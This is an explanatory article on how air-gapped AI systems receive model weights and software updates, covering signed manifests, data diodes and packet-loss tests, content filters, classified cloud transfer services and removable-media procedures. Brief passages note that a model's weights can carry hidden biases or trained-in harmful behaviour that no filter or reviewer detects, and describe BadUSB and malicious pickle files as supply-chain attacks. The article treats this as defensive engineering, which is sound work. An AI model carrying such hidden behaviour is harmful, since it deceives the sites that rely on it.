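# Air-gapped AI systems and how software updates and new model versions enter them

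## What is an air-gapped AI system, and what has to be brought into it?

An air-gapped AI system is a trained model, together with the software and computers that run it, on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Governments run such systems in classified computing centres, and power plants, laboratories and other sensitive sites have reasons to want them too. People inside can question the model much as they would any chatbot, but updating it takes more work. A connected server can fetch its own security patches, and a cloud provider can replace a model overnight without its customers doing anything. Behind an air gap, staff must choose each update, collect it on a connected machine, move it across and check it on the isolated side, where they can't look anything up online. Practitioners call the outside network, where staff collect updates, the "low side"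 and the inside network, where they use them, the "high side".

### What counts as an air gap

The standard definition of an air gap, from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), is an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automatic logical connection, so data crosses only when a person moves it. In Shirey's example, someone carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. US government glossaries adopted the wording almost unchanged. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credits it to a 2015 glossary for national security systems, and the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term in the same sense.

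The word "physically" in the definition causes trouble because a radio link is not obviously a physical connection. In October 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of web certificates agree on common rules, debated adding "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, expected the term to mean a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation. NIST's *logical perimeter* entry also records a looser sense, in which people commonly call the point where a human reviews a system's output an "air gap", whatever the wiring. The strict sense, with radio links also ruled out, is the useful one for updates because it means a file can't get in unless a person carries it.

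Other arrangements are often called air-gapped too. "On-premises" means only that the hardware stands on the owner's site. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained from scratch on a single graphics processor (GPU) at the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation, so that sensitive nuclear documents need never go to an outside provider. That aim doesn't require the machine to be offline. The security firm Synacktiv promises "fully air-gapped" language models, but the isolation it describes is mainly between processes, within a controlled network.

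The term "air gap" is also used for systems separated only by firewall rules or other software controls. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* includes "operational air gaps", in which procedures and human oversight control access through firewalls and VPNs, and TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps" between systems on the same network. These controls can leave holes. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a published design for an "air-gapped" AI agent on a cluster of machines intended to have no route out. Mikhalev discloses that until 20 October 2026 there was a route out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Version 1.5 closed this hole, which physically disconnecting the cluster would have prevented.

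In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe an "isolation-first" language-model server they built at University Hospital Bonn to handle patient data without removing names. One network zone accepts requests from the hospital's intranet, the model runs in an internal zone with no route to other networks, and an optional third zone permits narrow exceptions, such as checking staff logins against the hospital's directory. Automated tests try to reach the public internet from inside, and the system shuts down its own containers if a forbidden route opens. During a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists in July 2025, the monitoring detected no outside connection. The design is careful, and the hospital's data protection and security officers approved it. However, the server is connected to the live intranet of a hospital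 with more than 10,000 employees, and its isolation depends on configuration that an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, could change from a keyboard.

Data diodes are harder to classify. NIST's *Data Diode* entry describes a device that lets data travel in one direction only. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry adds the software usually sold with it, which copies databases and imitates servers on either side of hardware that physically cannot send anything back. This is far stronger than a firewall, but it fails both parts of the strict definition of an air gap because the link is permanent and data can cross it with no person involved.

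In *Air-Gapped*, a paper for the security training company SANS, Nguyen (2026) writes that modern architectures redefine isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". That may well describe where the industry is heading, but it makes the word "air-gapped" on its own close to useless for someone planning an update. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) offer a finer scale of five regimes in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*.

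| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link to the cloud | In the cloud, or partly on site | Continuously, managed by the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but speed or privacy favours local computing | On site, with the cloud as a fallback | Frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline, connects from time to time | On site | In scheduled windows |
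| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | On site | Signed files over controlled channels, including approved one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to external networks | On site, with everything installed in advance | Removable media or another controlled manual transfer |

Permanently installed diodes therefore belong to C3, and hand-carried discs and drives belong to C4. The scale is a proposal by two researchers, not a standard. They point out that it does not strictly measure connectivity, because C0 and C1 can have the same link and differ only in where the model runs. The scale also barely covers what enforces a disconnection. The Bonn server might count as C3 if judged only by its traffic, although only firewall rules keep it at that level.

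C3 and C4 sites can be grouped together for updates, because staff at both have to deliberately gather every file and verify it without outside help. The press calls both kinds of site air-gapped.

### Who runs them, and why

Intelligence agencies were early users. In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for the US intelligence community. A company executive said no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before (Fortune, 2024). Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had an OpenAI model delivered by hand. By the summer of 2026, air-gapped AI was available as a product line. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that US agencies could run NVIDIA's open models on isolated infrastructure, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. According to GovConWire, the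 US Air Force wants to build models on lower-classification networks and then move them to higher ones, which would make transfer between networks a routine step in production. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built, diode-equipped centres for national security and emergency response.

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, argue that national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure need AI on networks cut off from the outside world. They point out that a cloud provider can see every query its clients send, and that Samsung's proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. Data protection and localisation laws also make it risky to hand intelligence work and decision support to foreign companies, and a model supplied from outside may carry hidden biases that influence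 reports or executive decisions.

Much of this supports leaving the cloud, which does not require an air gap. A local server like Bonn's would have been enough to keep Samsung's code in the building. An air gap does not keep out hidden biases, because they are in the model's weights and are brought in with them. Moving a model onto local hardware does not by itself satisfy Europe's data protection law either. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that data minimisation depends on how an organisation processes data, wherever the machine is. A real air gap adds protection against adversaries able to get through a connected boundary, and the organisations that expect such adversaries are mostly the ones on Viggh and Tsagaratos's list.

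This protection also changes the main risks. In a cloud-connected system, the main worry is data leaking out over the network. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the decisive risks at C3 and C4 are the supply chain for updates, removable media, insiders and covert channels (hidden ways of signalling across the gap). An attacker who cannot connect to the system has a strong reason to hide an attack in something the site will bring in itself.

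### What an AI system needs from outside

There is a lot to carry. The Bonn server alone combines a model with vLLM, which is its inference server (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), plus a chat interface called OpenWebUI, the web server Nginx, and two monitoring tools, Prometheus and Grafana. Each has its own developers and its own releases. A general inventory looks like this:

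| Item | What it is for | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | A few gigabytes to over a terabyte |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Cutting text into the units the model handles; settings | Megabytes |
| Inference server, containers and libraries | Running the model; a container packs a program with the libraries it needs | Gigabytes to tens of gigabytes |
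| GPU drivers and firmware | Letting software use the processors | Hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes |
| Document indexes | Letting the model look things up in the site's documents | Grows with the documents |
| Test sets | Checking a new model before anyone relies on it | Kilobytes to gigabytes |
| Malware signatures | Recognising known malicious files | Hundreds of megabytes |
| Revocation lists | Naming keys and versions that the site must stop trusting | Kilobytes to megabytes |

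The figures for software, drivers, test sets and security data are only order-of-magnitude estimates for common packages. The size of a model's weights can be estimated more precisely by multiplying the number of parameters by the space each one takes. DeepSeek-R1, which Bonn ran, has 671 billion parameters. It takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 671 gigabytes at one byte, and even the smaller size exceeds the 640 gigabytes of memory on the eight GPUs in Bonn's server. Nowak and colleagues therefore used a compressed version. Four bits per parameter, a common setting, reduces the files to about 340 gigabytes. The 7-billion-parameter model that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, needs four or five gigabytes at similar compression.

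Some updates can be much smaller. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model, takes up megabytes, and a file of new instructions takes up kilobytes. Documents can enter as a knowledge pack, a signed and versioned bundle of texts with their search index, which changes what a model can look up without changing its weights. If the machine inside has little computing power, it makes sense to build the index outside. The Raspberry Pi took nearly 29 minutes just to convert 950 short passages into searchable form.

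An air-gapped system may also depend on components that nobody listed. Modern software is usually built to run with internet access, and it fetches packages, reports errors and sends notifications without anyone thinking of these as parts of the system. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends running the whole stack with all outbound traffic blocked to see what breaks, and estimates that this usually reveals five to fifteen dependencies the team did not know about. That is only a practitioner's estimate, but the test takes little effort. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a similar test by confining their software to a network containing only the machine itself. They note that this proves the software can run without a network but does not test its security against insiders or infected drives.

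Operators of isolated systems have carried in patches for decades, and the most obvious change with AI is the size of the files. An organisation used to moving patches of a few hundred megabytes now has to copy, scan and store a model file a thousand times larger, and keep the old version in case the new one performs poorly.

More fundamentally, nobody can review model weights by reading the file. A programmer with the source code can compare a patch with the previous version and see which lines changed, but two versions of a model may differ in billions of numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from any single one what the model will now do. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compare update types and classify full model weights as not auditable by humans, bundles of prompts as auditable, and knowledge packs as partly auditable, because a person can read the documents but not the numerical index. The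 inventory includes test sets because a site has to run new weights to learn how they behave.

New models also arrive quickly. Bonn held its pilot in July 2025 with a model that filled eight GPUs. When the paper came out in 2026, its discussion already pointed to newer models, such as GPT-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, that often fit on a single GPU and would run considerably faster. A site that keeps its old model can end up paying for hardware it no longer needs. It also can't fix a model that makes things up by switching to another one, which is a cloud customer's easiest remedy. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a conference talk about putting an AI service into production in an air-gapped defence environment, lists this problem along with the difficulty of running the model's tools without external services.

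### Hashes, manifests and signatures

The receiving side must check that each file is the one somebody approved, which it can do with standard cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the entire contents of a file. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. A 340-gigabyte weights file gets a fingerprint of the same length, and changing any byte of the file changes the fingerprint just as much.

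A manifest lists the files in an update with their hashes, a version number and other details. An invented one might read:

```
plant-assistant, version 14
model.safetensors       sha256 7b1f...
tokenizer.json          sha256 e04a...
inference-server.tar    sha256 55c9...
```

The publisher then signs the manifest, so that one signature over a few lines of text can protect hundreds of gigabytes of files. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The inside network needs a copy of the public key before the first update arrives, and can then check updates without contacting anyone outside. It verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the list. If someone has altered the weights on the way, their hash no longer matches. If the attacker also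 edits the manifest to show the new hash, the signature check fails.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis signed a manifest of SHA-256 hashes for a knowledge pack. In separate tests, they changed a passage and edited the manifest, and their Raspberry Pi rejected the pack each time.

A valid signature is evidence of approval, but the approval can be mistaken or incomplete. In Mikhalev's test, one signed file carried sixteen software images, the rules for admitting them and all their signatures into the isolated cluster. The cluster then rejected a model that was signed with the trusted key, because the model's bill of materials, also signed, listed its licence as GPL version 3. The site permits only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

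## How does a data diode carry a model across when nothing can answer back?

In an ordinary download, the receiving computer acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sending computer resends whatever went missing. A data diode is one-way, so no acknowledgement can come back. An operator can send a 700-gigabyte model through one and get no sign from the link that any of it arrived. Diodes still carry large files, using simple hardware and a good deal of supporting software.

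### The hardware

Data diodes commonly use light to carry data. *Cross-Domain Solutions with AWS* (AWS, 2024) describes a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at the sending end and a receiver at the other. Nothing at the receiving end can put light into the fibre, so a software change can't reverse the flow, as it could with a firewall.

Some commercial data diodes cost more than $100,000, but one can be built cheaply. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe a working diode they built for about $70 from an optical splitter and two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into light and back. The two ends of an Ethernet link normally negotiate before any data flows, so they looped some of the sender's light back into its own input to get it started. They covered the receiver's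 unused transmitting port with electrical tape.

### The relays on each side

Most file transfers run over TCP, which opens a connection with a handshake in which one machine sends a request, the other replies, and the first confirms. A diode blocks the reply, so the connection never opens. Looking up the receiver's hardware address on a local network also requires a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for two of the programs they tested.

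Diode systems solve this by placing a relay, a computer running transfer software, on each side. The outside relay accepts the file over a normal two-way connection and acknowledges receipt, then sends the file through the diode in UDP packets, which need no reply. The inside relay collects the packets, rebuilds the file and sends it over a new connection to its destination. This is usually an import station, an isolated computer where staff scan and verify incoming files before release.

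The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls this a "protocol break" and recommends it as a defence in its own right. A cross-domain solution is the complete system that guards a crossing between networks with different levels of trust, including its diodes, relays and filters. Because the original connection ends at the relay, an attack hidden in the structure of the network traffic has no direct path to the machines behind it, but an attack hidden in the file itself still gets through.

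With the relays in place, a "transfer complete" acknowledgement on an outside machine confirms only that the outside relay has the file. The inside network may have received none of it.

### One transfer, step by step

A 700-gigabyte model is 5.6 trillion bits, so it takes 5,600 seconds, or about 93 minutes, to cross a link that runs at 1 gigabit per second. Packet headers add a few per cent to that time.

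1. The outside relay splits the files into packets. Packets carrying 1,400 bytes fit inside a standard Ethernet frame, and the model fills 500 million of them.
2. It numbers each packet, so that the inside relay can put them in order and tell which are missing. In pydiode, the program that Story and den Besten wrote, a seven-byte header holds the packet's position, the number of packets in its group and the length of its contents.
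3. It adds repair data, extra packets from which the inside relay can reconstruct lost ones. Repair data equal to 20% of the model adds 100 million packets and stretches the crossing to 112 minutes.
4. It paces the packets, because the receiver has no way to ask for a slower rate.
5. The inside relay collects the packets, fills gaps from the repair data and writes the files to disk.
6. The inside network checks the files against the signed manifest. A single missing packet is enough to make a hash fail.
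7. Somebody inside confirms the result by another route, such as a phone call to the team that sent the model.

Reporting back to the sender is awkward at a classified site, because any message to the outside is itself a transfer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants cross-domain systems to "operate opaquely", giving users on the lower-security side no security-related feedback even when an operation fails. A prearranged message such as "version 14 accepted" or "send file 37 again" reveals little, but the site has to approve the channel for it. If the site allows no messages, the outside relay can only resend everything on a schedule.

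Splitting the model into separately hashed files lets the inside team use the return message to report which files failed. If one file out of 200 fails, the outside team can resend 3.5 gigabytes instead of 700.

### Why packets go missing, and two remedies

If one packet in a million is lost, the model arrives with about 500 gaps. Over a two-way connection, the receiver would request the missing packets again without the user noticing, but a diode prevents it from sending that request.

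Packets can be lost even between two machines joined by a short cable. Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode and compared fingerprints of the packets on both sides. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program was too slow to pick up packets that had already reached its computer. The default waiting area for these packets was 213 kilobytes, which a 1 gigabit link fills in less than two milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer than that, perhaps to write to disk, the computer discards whatever arrives next.

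Better receiving software therefore solves much of the problem. In one comparison, a program that received packets and wrote them out in the same thread completed only 33% of its transfers at 500 megabits per second. With a separate thread for writing, all 10,000 succeeded. Slowing the sender down doesn't always help, since the single-threaded version completed 99.6% of its transfers at full speed.

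Story and den Besten found unexplained losses lower in the system, at roughly one packet in 50 million. At that rate, about ten of the model's packets would be lost even if the receiver never fell behind.

One remedy is forward error correction, which sends calculated repair packets along with the data. In a simplified version, the sender protects the numbers 5, 8 and 2 by also sending their total, 15. If the 8 is lost, the receiver recovers it by subtracting 5 and 2 from 15. Practical codes use more complex arithmetic to produce many repair packets for each block. With an ideal code, a block of 100 data packets and 20 repair packets can be rebuilt from any 100 of the 120, so it survives the loss of any 20. If 500 lost packets were scattered at random across the model's five million blocks, it would be very rare for any block to lose more than one or two.

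Real losses come in clusters, though. In the trials with unexplained loss, between one and 109 packets disappeared, adjacent or close together. Losing 109 packets in a row would make a block of 120 unrecoverable if its packets were sent consecutively. The sender can prevent this by interleaving, sending one packet from each of ten blocks in turn. The same run then removes at most 11 packets from any block, and the block's 20 repair packets are more than enough to replace them.

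The other remedy is to send everything more than once. By default, pydiode sends a group of 100 packets and then sends the same group again, so the receiver can miss up to 100 packets in a row and still get a copy of each. If one packet in a million were lost, and losses were independent, both copies of a given packet would be lost once in a trillion times. The chance of any gap in the whole model would then be about one in 2,000. Sending everything twice doubles the traffic, so the 700-gigabyte model takes 187 minutes at full speed.

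Story and den Besten tested both remedies on Linux by sending one gigabit of random data 10,000 times at each setting. The table gives the settings they picked as the fastest reliable ones. The last column is an estimate made by multiplying their times by 5,600. It is probably slightly high because each short trial includes some starting and stopping time.

| Program | Protection against loss | Time for 1 gigabit | Estimate for 700 GB |
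|---|---|---|---|
| lidi | 50% repair data | 1.61 s | 2 h 30 min |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 2.35 s | 3 h 39 min |
| Minimal test program | None, but capped at 500 Mbit/s | 2.45 s | 3 h 49 min |
| UDPcast | 25% repair data, capped at 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s | 6 h 11 min |

The 20% repair data in the worked example might not have been enough on these machines. With lidi, 0.47% of the one-gigabit transfers failed at 10% repair data and 0.05% failed at 25%. For a model sent in 5,600 pieces, those rates mean about 26 and three failed pieces, respectively. At lidi's default of 2% repair data, about 40 pieces would fail. With netcat, a general-purpose networking tool that has no protection against loss, more than 300 would fail.

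Ten thousand gigabits is 1.25 terabytes, less than two copies of the model, so even a setting with no failures in these tests could still fail once every few models. A site should test its own link for days with files of realistic size. When Story and den Besten repeatedly sent much longer streams between two Mac minis, the computers crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of testing, apparently because of a fault in the operating system.

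### What the direction protects

A diode guarantees that data flows only one way, and its direction determines whether it protects a system's secrets or its integrity. Two formal security models from the 1970s define these protections. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system's secrets are protected if no information can leave it, even if an attacker has compromised it. Under the Biba model, its integrity is protected if nothing from a less trustworthy system can enter.

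An inward diode gives the first kind of protection. *Importing Patches to a Secure Network*, by the diode maker Nexor, describes a project for a UK government agency in which patches come in through a link that offers no way for data to leak out. The same link will also carry malware in. Malware that gets inside can't send anything back through the diode, which makes espionage much harder. But the diode does little against sabotage, because the malware can still delete files, corrupt results or stop the model from running, and later files could bring it new instructions.

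Power plants use outward diodes, which let data leave but not enter, to publish operating data while keeping attackers away from the controls. A data sheet from Owl Cyber Defense (2023) describes a plant that sends readings from its historian, a database of past sensor measurements, through a diode to Amazon's cloud for monitoring and analysis. Nothing can come back through that diode, so if the plant runs a language model inside, the model's patches and new versions need a separate way in.

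Some plants are better off keeping the model outside. A model that only analyses exported sensor readings can run on the connected side of an outward diode, where its owner can replace it at any time. Its advice can't return over the link, so a person has to read it and decide whether to act. This arrangement doesn't work for an assistant that needs access to confidential documents or has to work inside the control room during an outage.

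Sites that need traffic both ways can install two diodes pointing in opposite directions, each with its own filters. This is a common design for two-way cross-domain systems, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, but the pair no longer guarantees, as a single diode would, that data can travel only one way. The agency's list of threats includes an attacker who sends malicious software in by one path to leak data out by the other. Each diode still allows traffic in only one direction, so stopping this attack depends on the filters.

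### Content filters, and why model weights don't suit them

An inward diode does not check what it carries, so secure sites usually put a content filter at the boundary. The filter inspects incoming files and rebuilds them where it can. Antivirus software looks for known bad content, while the stronger filters let through only what matches a description of good content.

The best-known official method is the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) pattern for safely importing data, which Tutin, writing for the filter company Glasswall, sums up as "transform and verify". For example, software first converts a Word document with a malicious macro (a small program embedded in the file) into a much simpler format that cannot contain macros. A separate checker then verifies that the result follows the simple format's rules, and the inside network can turn it back into a usable document. Everfox's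 *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) puts some of this checking in dedicated hardware, which is harder for a malicious file to subvert than an ordinary program.

The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture*, published in May 2026, moves away from fixed designs. It describes cross-domain security as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows, and warns against treating it as a single box between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency is phasing out the older import and export patterns and now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. Transforming and verifying documents still makes sense within such a pipeline, but a site designing a new system should start from the newer guidance.

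The US equivalent is Raise the Bar, a set of requirements from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it covers all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information, and those that vendors sell for export. NSA updates it every year (Adam, 2024, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, slides for the Department of Defense), and new or changed systems go through laboratory testing. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* describes separation enforced by hardware as one of its most important requirements. Raise the Bar applies to the crossing as a whole, so meeting it doesn't certify any particular model that passes through.

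These methods suit documents because a document can lose most of its hidden structure and still be useful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends conversions that deliberately discard some of the original data while keeping the meaning. A reader can get the same information from a report after it has been converted to plain text and simple images.

A filter can check the container that holds a model's weights. The safetensors format, for example, stores a short description of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers, so a filter can confirm that the sizes match and that nothing extra follows the last table. It can also reject pickle files, an older format that can run code when a program opens them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite research in which malicious pickle files got past the scanners on public model hubs, so banning the format is safer than trying to detect the malicious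 files.

Inside the model file's container, almost any number is a valid weight, so a filter that checks the file against a schema, a formal description of valid contents, can't detect that somebody has trained the model to behave badly. Rounding the weights is the closest equivalent to a lossy conversion, but it may reduce the model's quality and is not guaranteed to remove a harmful behaviour. Human review doesn't solve this problem either. The rules for classified systems from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), require a strictly limited list of approved people to authorise transfers. Such a person can vouch for where a model came from and why the site needs it, but not for how it will behave.

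Conversion also interferes with hash checks, because a file with even one changed weight no longer matches the manifest that the publisher signed outside. The site must either pass the weights through unchanged, or convert them and have a trusted machine sign a new manifest for the result. If the site converts them, the people inside are trusting the filter as well as the publisher. It is usually simpler to pass the weights through unchanged, in which case the site restricts the file format and verifies the original hash.

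Software updates have a related problem because guidance on importing documents aims to strip out active code, and an inference server or GPU driver is almost entirely active code. A filter can unpack a container, scan its files and reject unexpected types, but it can't remove the code without breaking the update.

### One-way services into classified clouds

Some sites don't have to build a crossing because cloud companies run them as services for the US government. AWS Diode moves data from one cloud security domain to another. As of December 2020, its sole purpose was to support the US government by controlling data flowing into Amazon's classified regions. Customers place files in ordinary cloud storage on one side and receive them on the other. The service can carry compiled code as well as documents. These details may have changed, because Amazon has since marked *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud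 Infrastructure* (2020), a chapter of the AWS paper that describes the service, as historical reference only.

Microsoft has a similar service, which was approved to move software from its government cloud into its Secret cloud (Foster, 2023, *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret and generally available*). The service uses hardware-enforced one-way transfer and content filters that run in the cloud. Microsoft was the first cloud provider to get this approval while meeting the Raise the Bar requirements.

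The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, adopted Amazon's cross-domain service in 2025 for its software developers. Mohseni (2025) writes in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that moving software from the unclassified side to the classified side had often meant burning CDs by hand. An approved automatic route is an improvement for a team that issues patches every week, but the network is then no longer strictly air-gapped.

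None of these announcements gives a speed or a maximum file size, the figures someone planning to move a 700-gigabyte model needs first. Vendors tend to report other figures. Predoiu reports in *NATO Naval Force Achieves NCSC-Certified Cross Domain File Security* that a filtered system from the security company OPSWAT scaled to more than a million files a day, or about 12 a second. If the average file were one megabyte, which is only a guess, the system would handle about 93 megabits per second, and the model would take almost 17 hours to transfer at that rate. A buyer should ask for a timed test with one very large file, from upload outside to release inside, with every filter switched on.

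### What it costs, and how it fails

The fibre accounts for little of the cost of an approved crossing. Adam says that developing a new cross-domain system takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects running costs to be well above those of other systems of similar scale, partly because the work needs specialists with security clearances. AWS notes that once a system has its authority to operate, changing its filtering rules without affecting that approval can be cumbersome. A site that approves its filters for documents and small patches may therefore have to go back to its assessors before it can import a model.

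Relays are the easiest part to get wrong, because the diode blocks return traffic only on its own fibre. In their laboratory, Story and den Besten joined the sending and receiving computers with a second, ordinary network cable to automate the tests. That was sensible for an experiment, but at a real site, a forgotten management cable of the same kind would undo the protection.

The inside relay is also exposed to attack, since it must process whatever the outside sends. Less code gives an attacker fewer mistakes to exploit and an auditor less to read. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code of its own. Lidi has 3,592, but it relies on third-party packages that add 887,355 more. The relays and filters also need security patches, which must enter through the same guarded boundary or be carried in by hand.

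The most distinctive fault of one-way links is silent failure. When lidi's transfers failed in the tests, its receiving program never exited. One UDPcast receiver waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet, and finished normally only after the researchers sent the data again. On a Mac, the minimal test program finished much too quickly when its sender had no speed limit, because the operating system was discarding packets before they left the machine. An operator watching only the sending side could have mistaken this for a fast, successful transfer.

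The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that, where secrecy or integrity matters most, a faulty system block everything until it can work securely again. This protects the inside network but stops updates from arriving, and an empty import folder looks the same whether the link has broken or nobody has sent anything. To help staff inside tell the difference, the outside relay can send a small numbered test file every hour and number the updates in sequence. If test file 412 follows test file 409, or none arrives by the end of the hour, the inside network can raise an alarm without sending anything out.

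## How do models and patches travel on removable media, and how have such media been used in attacks?

A site with no permanent link to the outside needs someone to carry in models and patches on a disc or drive. Sites with a data diode may do the same when the link fails or a delivery is too big for it. The hard part is knowing what is on the drive, who has handled it and where it goes afterwards. This matters because malware has been crossing air gaps on memory sticks since at least 2008.

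### One update, from request to use

Suppose a power plant runs an offline AI assistant and its engineers want to install version 14, a 700-gigabyte model. Two documents cover much of the process. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide for sites with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Portable Media Scanning Stations / Kiosk Cyber Security Controls Evaluation Template* (2018), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's policy organisation, explains how to protect import stations, which nuclear plants call kiosks. The procedure below uses common practice for the steps they don't cover.

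An engineer files a request that names the model, version, publisher, target machine and reason, and someone else approves it. NIST recommends that organisations forbid portable media unless they have expressly authorised its use for specific people and purposes. The approval is more useful if it includes the hash of the publisher's manifest, because everyone who handles the files later can then confirm that they are the ones the approver meant.

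The outside team downloads the files on a dedicated computer, checks the publisher's signature and scans everything for malware. One scanner isn't enough, because each misses malware that others catch. For scanning kiosks, the Nuclear Energy Institute recommends more than one scanning engine, or a list of permitted files. At least one engine should use heuristics, which look for suspicious features instead of matching known malware.

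Malware scanners can skip model files because they are too large. ClamAV, a popular free scanner, has long had a limit of about 2 gigabytes per file, and by default it raises no alert when it skips a file for being too big. Publishers often split weights into pieces of 4 or 5 gigabytes, so a scan could finish in seconds and report no threats after examining almost nothing. The team can check for this beforehand by scanning an archive that contains a harmless test virus and is as large as a real piece of the model.

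Once the files pass, the team signs its own manifest so that staff inside can confirm that their organisation, as well as the publisher, approved the delivery. The team writes everything to a drive that the organisation bought, because NIST treats devices from other sources as untrusted. STIGViewer, a reference site for US security requirements, reproduces a NIST control under which organisations consider wiping portable drives, even new ones, before first use or whenever they can't show who has had them. The team encrypts the drive, reads the files back to check their hashes, and sends the unlocking code by a separate route.

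Staff then put the drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag and log the drive's serial number, the seal number, the people handling it, and the date and time. Two people carry it, which makes it much harder for one insider to swap the drive on the way. NIST suggests encryption or a locked container for transport and doesn't mention a second courier, but encryption alone won't prevent a swap, since the insider can encrypt the substitute too.

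At the import station, staff check the seal against the log, connect the drive and unlock it. They scan the files again, verify the signatures and recompute every hash. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, only administrators can change a kiosk, and ordinary users can only scan files and copy them from one medium to another. The outside drive can therefore stay at the kiosk. Staff copy the checked files to a second drive that belongs to the inside network and carry that one in.

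The site can quarantine the files for a few days and then rescan them with newer malware signatures to catch threats the first scan missed. If the scanning station receives new signatures only monthly, the ones it uses may be a month old. Quarantine helps more with software than with model weights, since scanners can't judge how a model will behave. For an urgent security patch, the wait may do more harm than good. When the hold ends, a second approver releases the files to an internal test machine for further work before the model goes into service.

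After the transfer, staff can wipe and reuse the drive, lock it away as a backup copy of version 14, or destroy it. At a classified site, the drive normally stays inside, because a writable drive that has been connected to a classified machine may now contain secrets. *Removable Media and Mobile Devices*, a US Department of Defense training document, lists this kind of spillage among the risks of removable media, along with malicious code. Overwriting a flash drive doesn't reliably erase it, because the drive has spare memory cells that the computer can't reach. If the drive is encrypted, staff can destroy the key instead, which makes the contents unreadable if the encryption was sound. NIST asks organisations to review, approve, track and document the wiping, whichever method they use.

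### Discs, drives and memory sticks

The choice of medium affects how long the transfer takes and which attacks the site has to guard against. The times in this table are for writing the 700-gigabyte model once at typical speeds, which vary a good deal between products.

| Medium | Capacity | Number needed | Time to write | Attacks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD, write-once | 4.7 GB | 149 | About 9 hours at best, plus changing discs | Malicious files |
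| Blu-ray, write-once | 100 GB | 7 or 8 | Nearly 11 hours at 18 MB/s | Malicious files |
| USB memory stick | 1 TB | 1 | About 2 hours at 100 MB/s | Malicious files, hostile firmware, data carried out, theft |
| Encrypted solid-state drive | 2 TB | 1 | 23 minutes at 500 MB/s | Malicious files, hostile firmware, data carried out |

After writing the files to the drive, the team reads them back. Staff inside then scan them, check their hashes, copy them to the second drive and copy them off again. At 500 megabytes per second, these six passes through the data take about two hours and 20 minutes, not counting the time spent carrying the drives. Scanning with several engines will probably be slower than that rate.

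Every USB device contains a controller, a small computer that runs its own software, called firmware. In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could reprogram the controllers in some ordinary memory sticks to make a stick register with the computer as a keyboard and type commands. They called the attack BadUSB. Malware scanners can't detect it because they read the files on the stick, not the controller's firmware. Wiping the files doesn't remove it either.

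Import stations can refuse new keyboards, and NIST recommends restricting which devices a computer will accept. Both measures help, but an attacker can copy the ID numbers that a computer uses to recognise a device. Some of the better encrypted drives also reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature.

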